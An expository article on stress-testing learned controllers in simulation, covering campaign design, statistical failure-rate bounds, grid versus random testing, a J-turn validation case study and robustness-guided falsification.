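# Stress-testing learned controllers in simulation: what synthetic campaigns can and cannot certify

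## Controllers, simulated campaigns and the claims made from them

A controller is the rule that turns a machine's measurements into commands, usually many times a second. Autopilots, cruise control, walking robots and satellites that must keep an antenna pointed at Earth all use one. Engineers traditionally derived these rules from the machine's equations of motion. For many newer controllers, a training program instead adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, by trial and error or from recorded data, until the network scores well at the task. Developers do much of this training in simulation. They also test the controller there, running a simulated machine through thousands or millions of invented situations before the controller operates a real one. Companies and regulators then have to decide what safety claims those tests support.

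### The closed loop

Cruise control is the standard classroom case. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, model a 1600 kg car in fourth gear that should hold 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car is the plant, meaning the physical system under control or the equations that stand for it. Here the plant is a balance of forces:

m · dv/dt = F − F_gravity − F_rolling − F_drag

where m is the mass, v the speed and F the push of the engine. The controller measures the speed and sets the throttle u, a number between 0 and 1, by the rule

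u = k_p · (v_set − v) + k_i · z

where z is the running total of the speed error so far, and k_p and k_i are two fixed numbers, the gains. Each throttle setting changes the speed, and the changed speed is the next measurement. Controller and plant running together like this form a closed loop. On a flat road the throttle sits at 0.17. When a 4° hill begins, the car slows, the error grows and the throttle opens almost fully. The speed drops by less than 1 m/s and is back at 20 after about 20 seconds.

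Engineers have to test the loop as well as the rule. Sensible throttle settings at a thousand separate speeds would not show whether the car holds its speed, because in the loop each command affects the next speed, and small errors can die out or build up.

### Designed and learned controllers

Murray and Åström can calculate gains on paper. Near 20 m/s the car behaves roughly like dv/dt = −a·v + b·u, where v and u are now measured as departures from their steady values, a is about 0.010 and b is about 1.32. To get a loop that responds at a chosen rate ω with a chosen damping ζ, a designer sets k_p = (2ζω − a)/b and k_i = ω²/b. The derivation holds only in fourth gear, at speeds near 20 m/s and with the throttle between its stops. On a 6° hill the throttle hits its upper stop, and a reader of the derivation can tell that it no longer applies.

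Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a controller to make a four-legged robot walk by running 8192 simulated copies of the robot in parallel for about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The controller is a neural network that takes in 45 numbers, such as joint angles, joint speeds and tilt, and outputs target positions for 12 joints. The training objective and the training distribution shaped the network. The objective is a score that rises when the robot follows joystick commands and falls when it slips, topples or strains its motors. The distribution is the range of simulated conditions in which the robot practised.

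Both affect the controller's behaviour. A version trained only on flat ground, with no variation in the simulated physics, fell in 9 of 10 trials across the side of a real slope. A version trained on slopes of up to 20° either made it across or stopped halfway, and Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to stop in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling. On a wet vinyl sheet, a policy trained at one fixed friction value fell in 3 of 10 trials, while a policy trained over a range of values fell in none of 10. This difference is only suggestive, because with three falls in twenty trials, chance alone would put all three on the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.

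The general difficulty, according to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), is that networks train on a finite set of samples while stability has to hold across the whole domain. Aviation engineers meet the same gap in their paperwork. Under their software rules, a reviewer should trace each requirement through a design document to the code, but a trained network has no intermediate design to trace, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The paper partly attributes the problem to non-determinism, which seems wrong because a network with frozen weights is a fixed function apart from rounding. The missing design is enough of a problem on its own. When a designed controller fails, there is usually a written assumption to check.

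### Why testing moved into simulation

RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* notes that physical testing is expensive and slow, and that it gives engineers limited control over the conditions and a limited view of what happened. Physical testing can also be dangerous. A robot dog can fall over nine times in an afternoon with little harm, but an equivalent trial with an airliner would be too dangerous to run.

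Rare events make the case for simulation even stronger. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating self-driving cars' reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) reported in February that its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, near the bottom of that range. But the cars drove much of that distance in public service, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. In August, Waymo (2026) reported millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation.

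It is often impractical to prove mathematically that a controller is safe. As Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proof methods need a model of the controller's internals and must consider every possible execution, so they work on small networks but are hard to apply to large ones. Simulation requires much less, because a tester can treat the controller as a black box, feed it situations and watch what it does.

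### The parts of a campaign

A campaign is a planned set of simulated runs. It has a plant model, a disturbance model, the controller's code, a specification, a choice of runs and a pass-or-fail test. A mistake in any one of these can invalidate the result.

The plant model supplies the physics. Murray and Åström's car model includes a mass, a drag coefficient and an engine curve but no wind, so a million runs would not show what a headwind does to the car. In legged robots, the sensitive quantities include joint friction, rotor inertia and the delay between command and motion. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warn that small differences in the model can matter a great deal on hardware. They also describe how teams come to rely on one carefully calibrated "validation sim" for both training and checking. If that simulator's friction is wrong, training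 fits the controller to the wrong friction, and the controller then passes a test that has the same error.

It is hard to say how often this causes problems. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, write that policies trained purely in simulation "frequently prove unsafe or unreliable on physical hardware", while Morgenstein and colleagues say that calibrating, training and deploying has worked well in practice. Neither group gives a count. Morgenstein and colleagues are describing teams that put extensive effort into calibration, which may explain most of the difference.

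The disturbance model defines what can push the plant off course, such as hills, passengers, sensor noise and other drivers, and how often each occurs. If its range is too narrow, the simulation never produces the dangerous case. If the range is right but the frequencies are wrong, each run is still valid, but any probability calculated from the runs is not.

The simulation has to run the same controller code as the machine. Murray and Åström's controller has an optional correction that stops z from building up while the throttle is at its limit. On the 4° hill the throttle never reaches its limit, so the controller behaves identically with and without the correction, and an engineer could not tell from a campaign of gentle hills which version was in the car. With neural networks, the risk lies in converting the trained network for the onboard computer. *Implementation of airborne ML models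 with semantics preservation* (2025) describes guidance in preparation for aviation that makes this conversion a separate development step, in which developers must show that the implemented network preserves the trained network's semantics.

The specification states exactly what counts as acceptable behaviour in a run. In one example from Corso and colleagues' survey, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. A specification can be precise and still be the wrong one. The robot that stopped halfway across the slope satisfies "never falls over" but violates "reaches the other side within a minute". Without the time limit, no finite run could violate the second specification, because the robot might always set off again later.

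Murray and Åström vary one thing at a time in their car simulations. They try masses of 1200, 1600 and 2000 kg on the 4° hill, and they try the 6° hill with only the 1600 kg car. That is reasonable for teaching, but a test campaign designed this way would miss a failure. By their equations, a 2000 kg car needs about 2440 newtons to hold 20 m/s on the 6° hill, and the engine delivers about 2110 at full throttle in fourth gear. The car keeps slowing until someone shifts down, whatever the controller gains. The 1600 kg car needs only about 2000 newtons, so it can hold its speed.

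The last part is the pass-or-fail test, the program that compares each recorded run with the specification. If the test reads the speed only once every five seconds, it can miss a brief dip. It also cannot check whether the speed recovers within twenty seconds of the start of a hill if the run ends after ten.

### Three tasks for a campaign

Corso and colleagues sort what testers do with a simulator into three tasks. Let x be the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, p(x) how likely that sequence is, and f(x) the resulting behaviour.

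1. Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates the specification.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that lead to a violation, find the one with the largest p(x).
3. Failure probability estimation: work out P_fail, the share of runs that would end in violation if disturbances arose as often as p says.

For the cruise control, falsification might return an overloaded car on the steepest hill in the country. That is a real failure of the model, but it may not be a priority for anyone. The most likely failure would be more ordinary, such as a family car with luggage on a well-known motorway climb. The failure probability would be the fraction of journeys on which the speed sags. Only falsification can be done without p(x), which is useful because p(x) is often the part testers know least about.

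*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats probability estimation as the most useful of the tasks, because a tester who estimates the probability of failure also collects failures and can then pick out the most likely one. This holds if the campaign finds failures. With enough runs, a campaign that finds none can still give an upper bound on the probability, but it gives the engineer no failures to fix.

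### Four claims

People draw four different claims from all this work:

1. No failure was found.
2. The failure probability is below p.
3. No failure exists in the model.
4. The machine is safe.

It is easy to slide from finding no failure to claiming that a system is safe. Corso and colleagues, who are careful elsewhere, let testers call a system safe once "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances has found no failure, but that conclusion depends entirely on what counts as adequate. *Black box safety validation*, from the same research group at the Stanford AI Lab, lists as an open question how sure anyone can be of safety when a search has found no failure.

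"No failure was found" describes only the runs that the testers carried out. Any campaign without a failed run supports the claim, and its value depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for failures.

To claim that "the failure probability is below p", testers must draw the runs at random from the disturbance model, or correct for the bias, and state how many runs they made and with what confidence the bound holds. A thousand runs without a failure from a directed search do not support the claim without such a correction, because the search did not sample situations as often as they occur in the world. The claim can also be true of a controller with a known fault. If one journey in a million puts the 2000 kg car on a 6° hill in fourth gear, and no other failures occur, the failure probability is below one in a hundred thousand.

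A single failing run refutes the claim "no failure exists in the model", but establishing it takes a proof that covers every case in the stated range. For example, the force needed to hold 20 m/s grows with both mass and slope, so checking the heaviest car on the steepest hill is enough. A 2000 kg car on a 4° hill needs about 1760 newtons and the engine can supply 2110, so the engine is strong enough for every car up to 2000 kg on every slope up to 4°. This calculation covers infinitely many cases, which sampling cannot do, but it doesn't show that the controller uses the engine well. Proving that takes more advanced tools, such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease shows that the system settles. For models with finitely many states, a computer can use model checking to go through all possible executions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*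 (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the two outcomes of model checking as confirmation in every case or a concrete counterexample.

A simulated result alone cannot support the claim that a machine is safe, because safety also depends on hardware, weather and people. For example, the cruise control's proof about engine force is correct but does not cover the effect of a headwind. A safety claim also needs comparisons with hardware, reasons to believe that the machine will stay inside its operating domain (the range of states, disturbances and surroundings its makers intend it to handle), a specification that captures the harms people care about and, eventually, a service record.

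### Soundness and completeness

Methods that aim to show that no failure exists are described in terms of soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both terms for programs that check neural networks and may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A method is sound if every statement it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true statement true.

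Suppose a checker tests whether the 2000 kg car can hold its speed on a given hill. The real limit in the model is about 5°. To save computation, the checker rounds every slope up to the next even number of degrees and returns "yes" only if the car can hold its speed on the rounded slope. For a 3° hill it tests 4° and correctly returns "yes". For a 4.5° hill it tests 6°, where the car fails, so it returns "unknown" even though the car could manage 4.5°. The checker is sound because it never approves a hill the car can't manage, but it is incomplete because it doesn't approve every hill the car can. Many practical tools for neural networks also give up completeness to save computation, by using bounds that are deliberately too wide.

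Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, points out that a bank can make its fraud check sound by refusing every payment, or complete by accepting every payment. Meyer thinks soundness usually matters more, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed error, but adds that people soon stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

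Szász and colleagues also apply the definitions to testing. A search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because it will always return "true" when no failure exists. It is not sound, because it may also return "true" when it has missed a failure. Anyone who takes a campaign that found no failures as proof that the model has none is using this kind of method.

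## What a count of clean or failed runs shows

If testers draw a campaign's runs at random and none fails, the number of runs sets an upper limit on the failure probability.

### The bound from clean runs

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. One run ends cleanly with probability 1 − p, and n runs all end cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. A controller that fails often is unlikely to produce a long clean streak. Testers therefore look for the value of p at which the streak they saw would have had only a 5% chance:

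(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When all n runs are clean, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most about 0.3% of runs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. If a large batch of controllers each failed in 0.3% of runs, about one in twenty would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure.

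Testers can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate after a failed run, but the limit is higher. With one failure in n runs the 95% limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.47%, and the testers need about 1,600 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 0.3%. They also have to set the number of runs in advance. If a team restarts the count after every failure and stops at its first 1,000 clean runs in a row, even a controller that fails once in 200 runs will eventually pass.

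### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers often aim for about one failure per billion hours of operation. By the same formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion clean hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system whose target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That target means one failure in ten billion hours on average. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined several ways around these long test times.

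One way to estimate a program's failure rate is to extrapolate from its repair history. The failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs, and a "reliability growth model" extends the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Even if the trend held that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

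Redundancy is another proposed way to reduce the testing needed. Suppose three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and a vote decides the output. If their failures are independent, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

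Of the ways around this limit, accelerated testing has changed the most since 1993. Butler and Finelli accepted that a slow system could undergo enough tests if each took a fraction of a second. They ruled this out for flight control, where the computer handles ten or more inputs a second and a test takes at least as long as real operation. Simulators on modern graphics cards can run much faster than real time. A cluster that simulated 8,192 machines at once, each at 100 times real speed, would complete three billion hours of simulated operation in about five months.

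The resulting bound would apply to the simulated machine. To apply it to a real one, the team would need a simulator that includes everything that could cause a failure once in a billion hours, and running more simulated hours cannot show that it does. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore still holds for the physical system, although the obstacle is now the model's accuracy rather than computing time.

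### Using evidence from before the test

Unlike the classical bound, Bayesian methods take into account what engineers knew before testing began. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution for something as rare as a fatal crash, and with few or no failures in the data, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

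Zhao and colleagues get around this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than g", where g is the engineering goal. The method then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the least favourable one. For a test with no failures, the confidence that the rate is below a claimed limit p is

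θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the initial confidence in the goal. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt just above p, because an unacceptable rate there is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

In the main example, p is the rate of fatal events for American drivers in 2013, 1.09 per hundred million miles, and g is a hundred times lower. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3/p and matches Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the goal is met needs 69 million such miles, while one who starts 10% sure needs 476 million.

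By the same formula, the two methods are roughly equal when prior confidence is about one half, and an assessor who starts 95% sure needs no miles. Much of the claim therefore depends on the prior evidence, and a reader should ask where it came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it from a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means, from the record of similar systems, and from failure-free simulation. They also show that with only this partial belief, no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than g.

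This is a useful reply to Butler and Finelli at moderate reliability levels, but it doesn't make the billion-hour target practical to test. Even 90% confidence in a goal a hundred times stricter only reduces the clean hours required from three billion to about 750 million, or 86,000 years on one machine. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

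### Independent runs, realistic conditions and one controller

The count n in these formulas is the number of independent runs, which can be much smaller than the total number of runs. Suppose testers draw ten roads at random and simulate 100 trips on each, and only the road decides whether the controller fails. If all 1,000 runs are clean, they count as only ten independent runs, so the correct bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, instead of 0.3%.

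Consecutive runs cause the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that repeatedly allows or blocks the main software's plan. Its successive decisions concern nearly the same speeds and distances, so treating them as independent is, they write, "only approximate, at best". To allow for such dependence, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the probability of a failure depend on whether the previous execution failed, and include the assessor's doubts about independence in the prior.

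A count can also omit important information, such as how a system failed. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor can brake for no reason or miss a real danger, but a log may record only that it failed. They show that an analyst using such a log can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to be cautious.

The runs must also match the conditions in which the controller will be used, because the failure probability depends on how often each situation arises. A lane-keeping controller that fails only on ice will fail more often in Norway than in Spain, so a thousand clean runs on Spanish roads are weak evidence of how reliable it would be in Norway.

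Finally, the controller has to stay the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that produced them. This is awkward for learned controllers because retraining can change every parameter in the network without changing the surrounding code.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how many clean miles a vehicle needs after an update. Suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and is then replaced by version B. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe, A's whole record counts for B. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed, because the assessor had strong direct evidence about A's design but knows B only by comparison with A.

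### A worst case with a confidence level

A pass-or-fail count doesn't record how close each run came to failing. The scenario approach keeps a number from each run, such as the largest tracking error, and makes a statement about the worst value. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes it as a way to solve optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints. Designing a controller that must work under every possible disturbance is such a problem, and the designer replaces the infinite set of constraints with a random sample.

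Mandrioli (2022), in *Control-Theoretical Perspective on Feedback-Based Systems Testing*, applies the idea to testing. The tester makes n independent random runs and records the worst result, w. Let ε be the probability that a future run turns out worse than w. The tester can claim that ε is no larger than a chosen value with confidence 1 − β, where

(1 − ε)^n = β

This is the clean-run bound again, with "fails" replaced by "does worse than anything seen so far". For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 runs. The formula requires no knowledge of how the results are distributed, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out that the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the chance of error. Lowering β from 5% to one in a million raises the number of runs from 299 to 1,375. Reducing ε by a factor of ten requires about ten times as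 many runs.

One of Mandrioli's examples is a simulated health-care service that must keep working when some of its providers fail. Each test measured the average number of attempts per request. The worst value was 1.85 from test 117 until test 226, which produced 2.08. This result was consistent with the method's 95% bound, which after 225 tests allowed up to 1.3% of future tests to be worse than 1.85. The method does not estimate how much worse such a test will be.

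Extreme value theory, an older technique, does attempt such an estimate by fitting a curve to the largest results. But in the same example, the estimated chance of exceeding 1.9 fell from 0.92% to 0.37% when Mandrioli fitted the curve to the top 25 results instead of the top 100, and the theory gave no way to choose between the two fits.

The formula above applies when the runs only measure a finished controller. If a designer also uses them to tune d parameters, the controller has partly adapted to the sample, and the standard result for convex problems becomes

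β = Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With ten parameters, the 299 runs become about 1,570. Training a neural network is not a convex problem and involves thousands of parameters or more, so this formula gives no help there. The practical answer is to keep fresh runs for the final test.

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends such fresh runs for estimating which states a system can reach. In its numerical examples, this "holdout" method gave tighter bounds from fewer samples than existing methods. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) finds that conformal prediction, a sampling method popular in machine learning, produces the same estimates of the reachable states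 as one version of the scenario approach. The choice among these methods therefore matters less than whether the samples are random and new to the controller.

### Grids give coverage but no probability

Testers often choose a few levels for each condition and run every combination, instead of drawing conditions at random. This grid is sure to include the extreme combinations, such as the heaviest car on the steepest hill, which random draws may miss. It also shows how conditions interact. It does not give a failure probability, because the testers chose how often each condition appears.

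To get one, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the conditions into groups and add up the failure probability in each group multiplied by how often that group occurs in use. If a controller fails in 40% of snowy runs and 1% of dry ones, a grid with equal numbers of each gives 20.5%. In a place where snow lies on 2% of trips, the figure is 1.8%. The calculation also needs runs that are representative within each group, and a single grid point at the middle of "snow" is not. (Testers who sample dangerous conditions more often on purpose can correct for it by importance sampling.)

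A grid is also not always better than random sampling at finding faults. Zhao and colleagues compare the two when a fault sits in a single group and the testers divide their runs equally among the groups. If that group is rare in operation, the grid puts more tests there than random sampling would, so it is more likely to find the fault. If the group is common and there are many others, the grid puts most of its runs elsewhere and random sampling does better.

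A grid of simulation runs with no failures cannot prove that the space between its points is safe unless the tester knows how quickly the behaviour can change from one point to the next. Dietrich and colleagues argue that any method for turning sampled bounds into certain ones needs extra assumptions of this kind, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, testing every combination of twelve variables at ten levels each takes a trillion runs.

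### The J-turn campaign

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) shows what a grid can reveal and how easily the grid's headline figure can mislead. It tests a learned controller called G-Maneuver on the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives away forwards in the same direction of travel. The earlier work behind the controller had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

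G-Maneuver outputs a five-phase schedule for the manoeuvre, with fixed pedal, steering and gear commands for each phase and conditions for switching to the next. The two most important conditions are the speed threshold, which is the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the heading threshold, which is the angle at which it begins to counter-steer. In the earlier work, language-model agents tuned the schedule after each simulated attempt, using a score that penalised heading error, collisions and jerky motion.

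Chandra Shekar and colleagues built a grid in the driving simulator CARLA with six dimensions:

- weather: clear, cloudy, fog or rain
- wait between placing the car in the scene and starting: 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 seconds
- speed threshold: 6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s
- heading threshold: 75°, 90° or 105°
- day or night
- time for which the simulation continues after the manoeuvre: 0, 5 or 10 seconds

The campaign covered 1,152 combinations, each run once. To pass, the car had to turn to within 10° of 180° while the controller was active and have almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second. It met the angle requirement in 215 runs (18.7%), but in 20 of these it was still spinning or sliding at the end, which left 195 accepted runs (16.9%). In most of the other runs the car turned too little, and in 299 it turned less than 30°.

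The last two dimensions were controls that should have had no effect, and they had almost none. The grid therefore contains 192 distinct physical settings, each run six times. The number of accepted runs is not a multiple of six, so at least one setting passed on some repeats and failed on others.

#### Two scores, two rankings

The team's simulation test harness also had a built-in score. It measured heading over the whole run, including the time after the controller had handed back control, and counted a run as a success if the result was within 25° of 180° and no collision flag appeared. Of the 156 runs it counted as successes, only 80 passed the stricter test. It also rejected 115 runs that passed the stricter test, so the two methods gave different results for 191 runs.

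The built-in score and the stricter test also ranked the settings differently. A speed threshold of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105° did best on the built-in score, with 54.2% success, but no run with those settings passed the stricter test. The car typically turned to 158° under control and coasted the rest of the way. A team that relied on the built-in score would have picked settings with which the car never finished the manoeuvre under control.

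Some of the disagreement has other causes. In 73 of the 191 runs, the car failed the built-in score only because the simulator raised a collision flag while resetting the scene. A heading of 158° is also within 25° of the target, so the wider tolerance would have passed many of these runs even if the car had not coasted. The reversal is still a good reason to write the specification before looking at results, since both scores seem like reasonable definitions of a completed J-turn.

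#### A search with fewer runs

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also asked whether a search with fewer runs could find the same safe regions. The search starts at the corners of the grid, narrows down any edge where one end passes and the other fails, tests the middle, and then tests every neighbour of each accepted point. They replayed it on the logged results, and it stopped after 631 runs, 55% of the grid.

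The search found 181 of the 195 accepted runs. The other 14 lay in two small safe regions, both at a heading threshold of 75°, with speed thresholds of 14 and 18 m/s. At those two settings, the search had sampled 36 and 32 points, and all of them had failed. Missing these regions is fairly harmless, because the team loses only some usable settings. Since the search tests all the neighbours of a safe point, it would catch a failing grid point next to one. Neither the search nor the full grid tests conditions between the levels.

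#### What the 16.9% measures

Two dimensions of the grid were the controller's own thresholds, so changing them changed the controller. The trained schedule has one value for each threshold, so at most one of the twelve threshold combinations, or 96 of the 1,152 runs, tested the schedule that training had produced. The grid therefore doesn't support an account as simple as that of Chandra Shekar and colleagues, who conclude that the controller works reliably in the conditions it was developed in and unreliably elsewhere, and who blame the test conditions for almost all of the drop from 90.11%.

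Six of the twelve combinations had no accepted runs, which pulls the average down sharply. The best combination, with a speed threshold of 10 m/s, passed 54 of its 96 runs. All 24 of its runs with a half-second wait failed, as did every such run on the grid, so it passed 54 of the other 72. Chandra Shekar and colleagues say the likely cause is that the car, unlike one in real driving, was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road.

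Fog, or the rolling start that came with it, explains much of what remains. Only 4.9% of fog runs passed, against 20.1% in clear weather and 22.6% in rain, although rain had the lowest friction. The grid cannot separate the two effects, because in the fog runs the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began. Across the whole grid, 14 fog runs passed, so in the best combination, with the car settled and no fog, between 40 and 54 of the 54 runs must have passed (74% to 100%).

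That range is biased in the controller's favour because it comes from the best of twelve combinations, picked afterwards. It is still compatible with the reported 90.11%. The campaign shows that the manoeuvre depends heavily on when the phases switch, and that the two thresholds interact. A later counter-steer prevented completion at 6 m/s but not at 10 m/s, which tests of one threshold at a time could have missed. The campaign does not show that the trained controller fails five times out of six on real roads, because the 16.9% is an average over a grid that gives fog the same weight as clear weather and an untrained schedule the same weight as a trained one.

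#### Two turns in a real car

The team then made two J-turns with an instrumented Mini Cooper S in an empty parking lot. They chose a reverse speed of about 6 m/s, in a region where the simulation predicted that the turn could succeed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared the results with the averages for accepted simulated runs:

| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
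| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.03 |
| Peak yaw rate (°/s) | 40.0 | 127.8 | 150.0 |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The heading matched, but this was almost certain once the real turns had succeeded. Accepted simulated runs lie between 170° and 190° by definition, so any successful real turn will be close to their average. The second real run was within the limit by 0.7°.

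The mismatch in acceleration and roll is better evidence. Speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, since the real car peaked at 5.6 m/s while simulated runs under the development conditions reached 12.8 m/s. But speed cannot explain why the real car rolled about ten times as much while accelerating sideways far less, because harder cornering makes a car lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

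The simulated acceleration is also physically impossible. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, tyres can supply about 8.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and the simulated average was nearly twice that. This casts doubt on the weather results, because the grid represented weather mainly through friction. It may explain why rain did no harm.

Both real turns succeeded, so the clean-run formula applies to them too, if they are independent draws from the same conditions. With n = 2, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78%.

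## Searching for failures on purpose

A controller that fails in one run in a million will pass a random campaign of 100,000 runs about nine times in ten. To find rare failures sooner, testers can use the result of each run to choose the next one. This directed search gives engineers failures to study and fix, but the fraction of runs that fail no longer directly estimates the controller's failure rate.

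### Turning a specification into a number

To steer a search, testers have to measure how close each run came to failing. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, test a neural network that steers a car along a road with a canal on either side. One of their requirements is that the car stays within 2 metres of the centre line for 200 time steps. They write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of a signal and when:

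□[0,200] (|d| < 2)

Here d is the distance from the centre line in metres, and □[0,200] means "at every step from 0 to 200". At any one step the car has a margin of 2 − |d|. The robustness value ρ of the run is the smallest of these margins:

ρ = min over t of (2 − |d_t|)

Suppose a short run has distances of 0.3, −0.9, 1.6 and 1.1 metres. The margins are 1.7, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so the robustness value is 0.4. If the third distance were 2.2 metres, the value would be −0.2, and the car would have broken the specification by 20 centimetres.

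Longer specifications follow the same pattern. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, because the condition only has to hold at one moment.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example of a near miss. A simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle early in the run and none later, the car peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the robustness value ρ is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, and ρ is about −0.2. A pass-or-fail test would give the first run the same result as a parked car, while ρ shows that a little more throttle might be enough to break the limit. ρ measures how close a run comes to violating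 the specification, which can differ from how close it comes to danger. The first car, for example, exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are up, which the specification allows.

Reducing a run to one number also loses information. A car that drifts to 1.6 metres once gets the same value as one that stays there for the whole run. If a specification combines metres with degrees, the units affect which margin is smaller, so testers have to rescale the margins. For some specifications, the value gives a search no direction. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that for rules about which gear the car is in, the value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 under most small changes to the input.

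### The falsification loop

Falsification searches for an input that makes the robustness value negative. The tester first describes the input with a few numbers. For the transmission model these are seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. Many tools then use simulated annealing, which Shi and colleagues set out as follows:

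1. Pick a random input, run the simulation and compute ρ. Stop if it is negative.
2. Change the input slightly and run the simulation again. Stop if ρ is now negative.
3. Keep the change if it lowered ρ. If it raised ρ by an amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature".
4. Lower T and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, start again from a new random input, until the budget of runs or time is used up.

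When T is 0.5, the search accepts 67% of changes that raise ρ by 0.2, but when T is 0.05, it accepts only 2%. Early on, the search can therefore leave an area where every small change raises ρ. Later it concentrates on the best area it has found.

Simulations are often slow, so several groups search a cheaper stand-in and then check the result on the original. In Shi and colleagues' car, the neural network took up 79% of the running time. They replaced it during the search with a one-line formula:

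steering = 0.207 × heading − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

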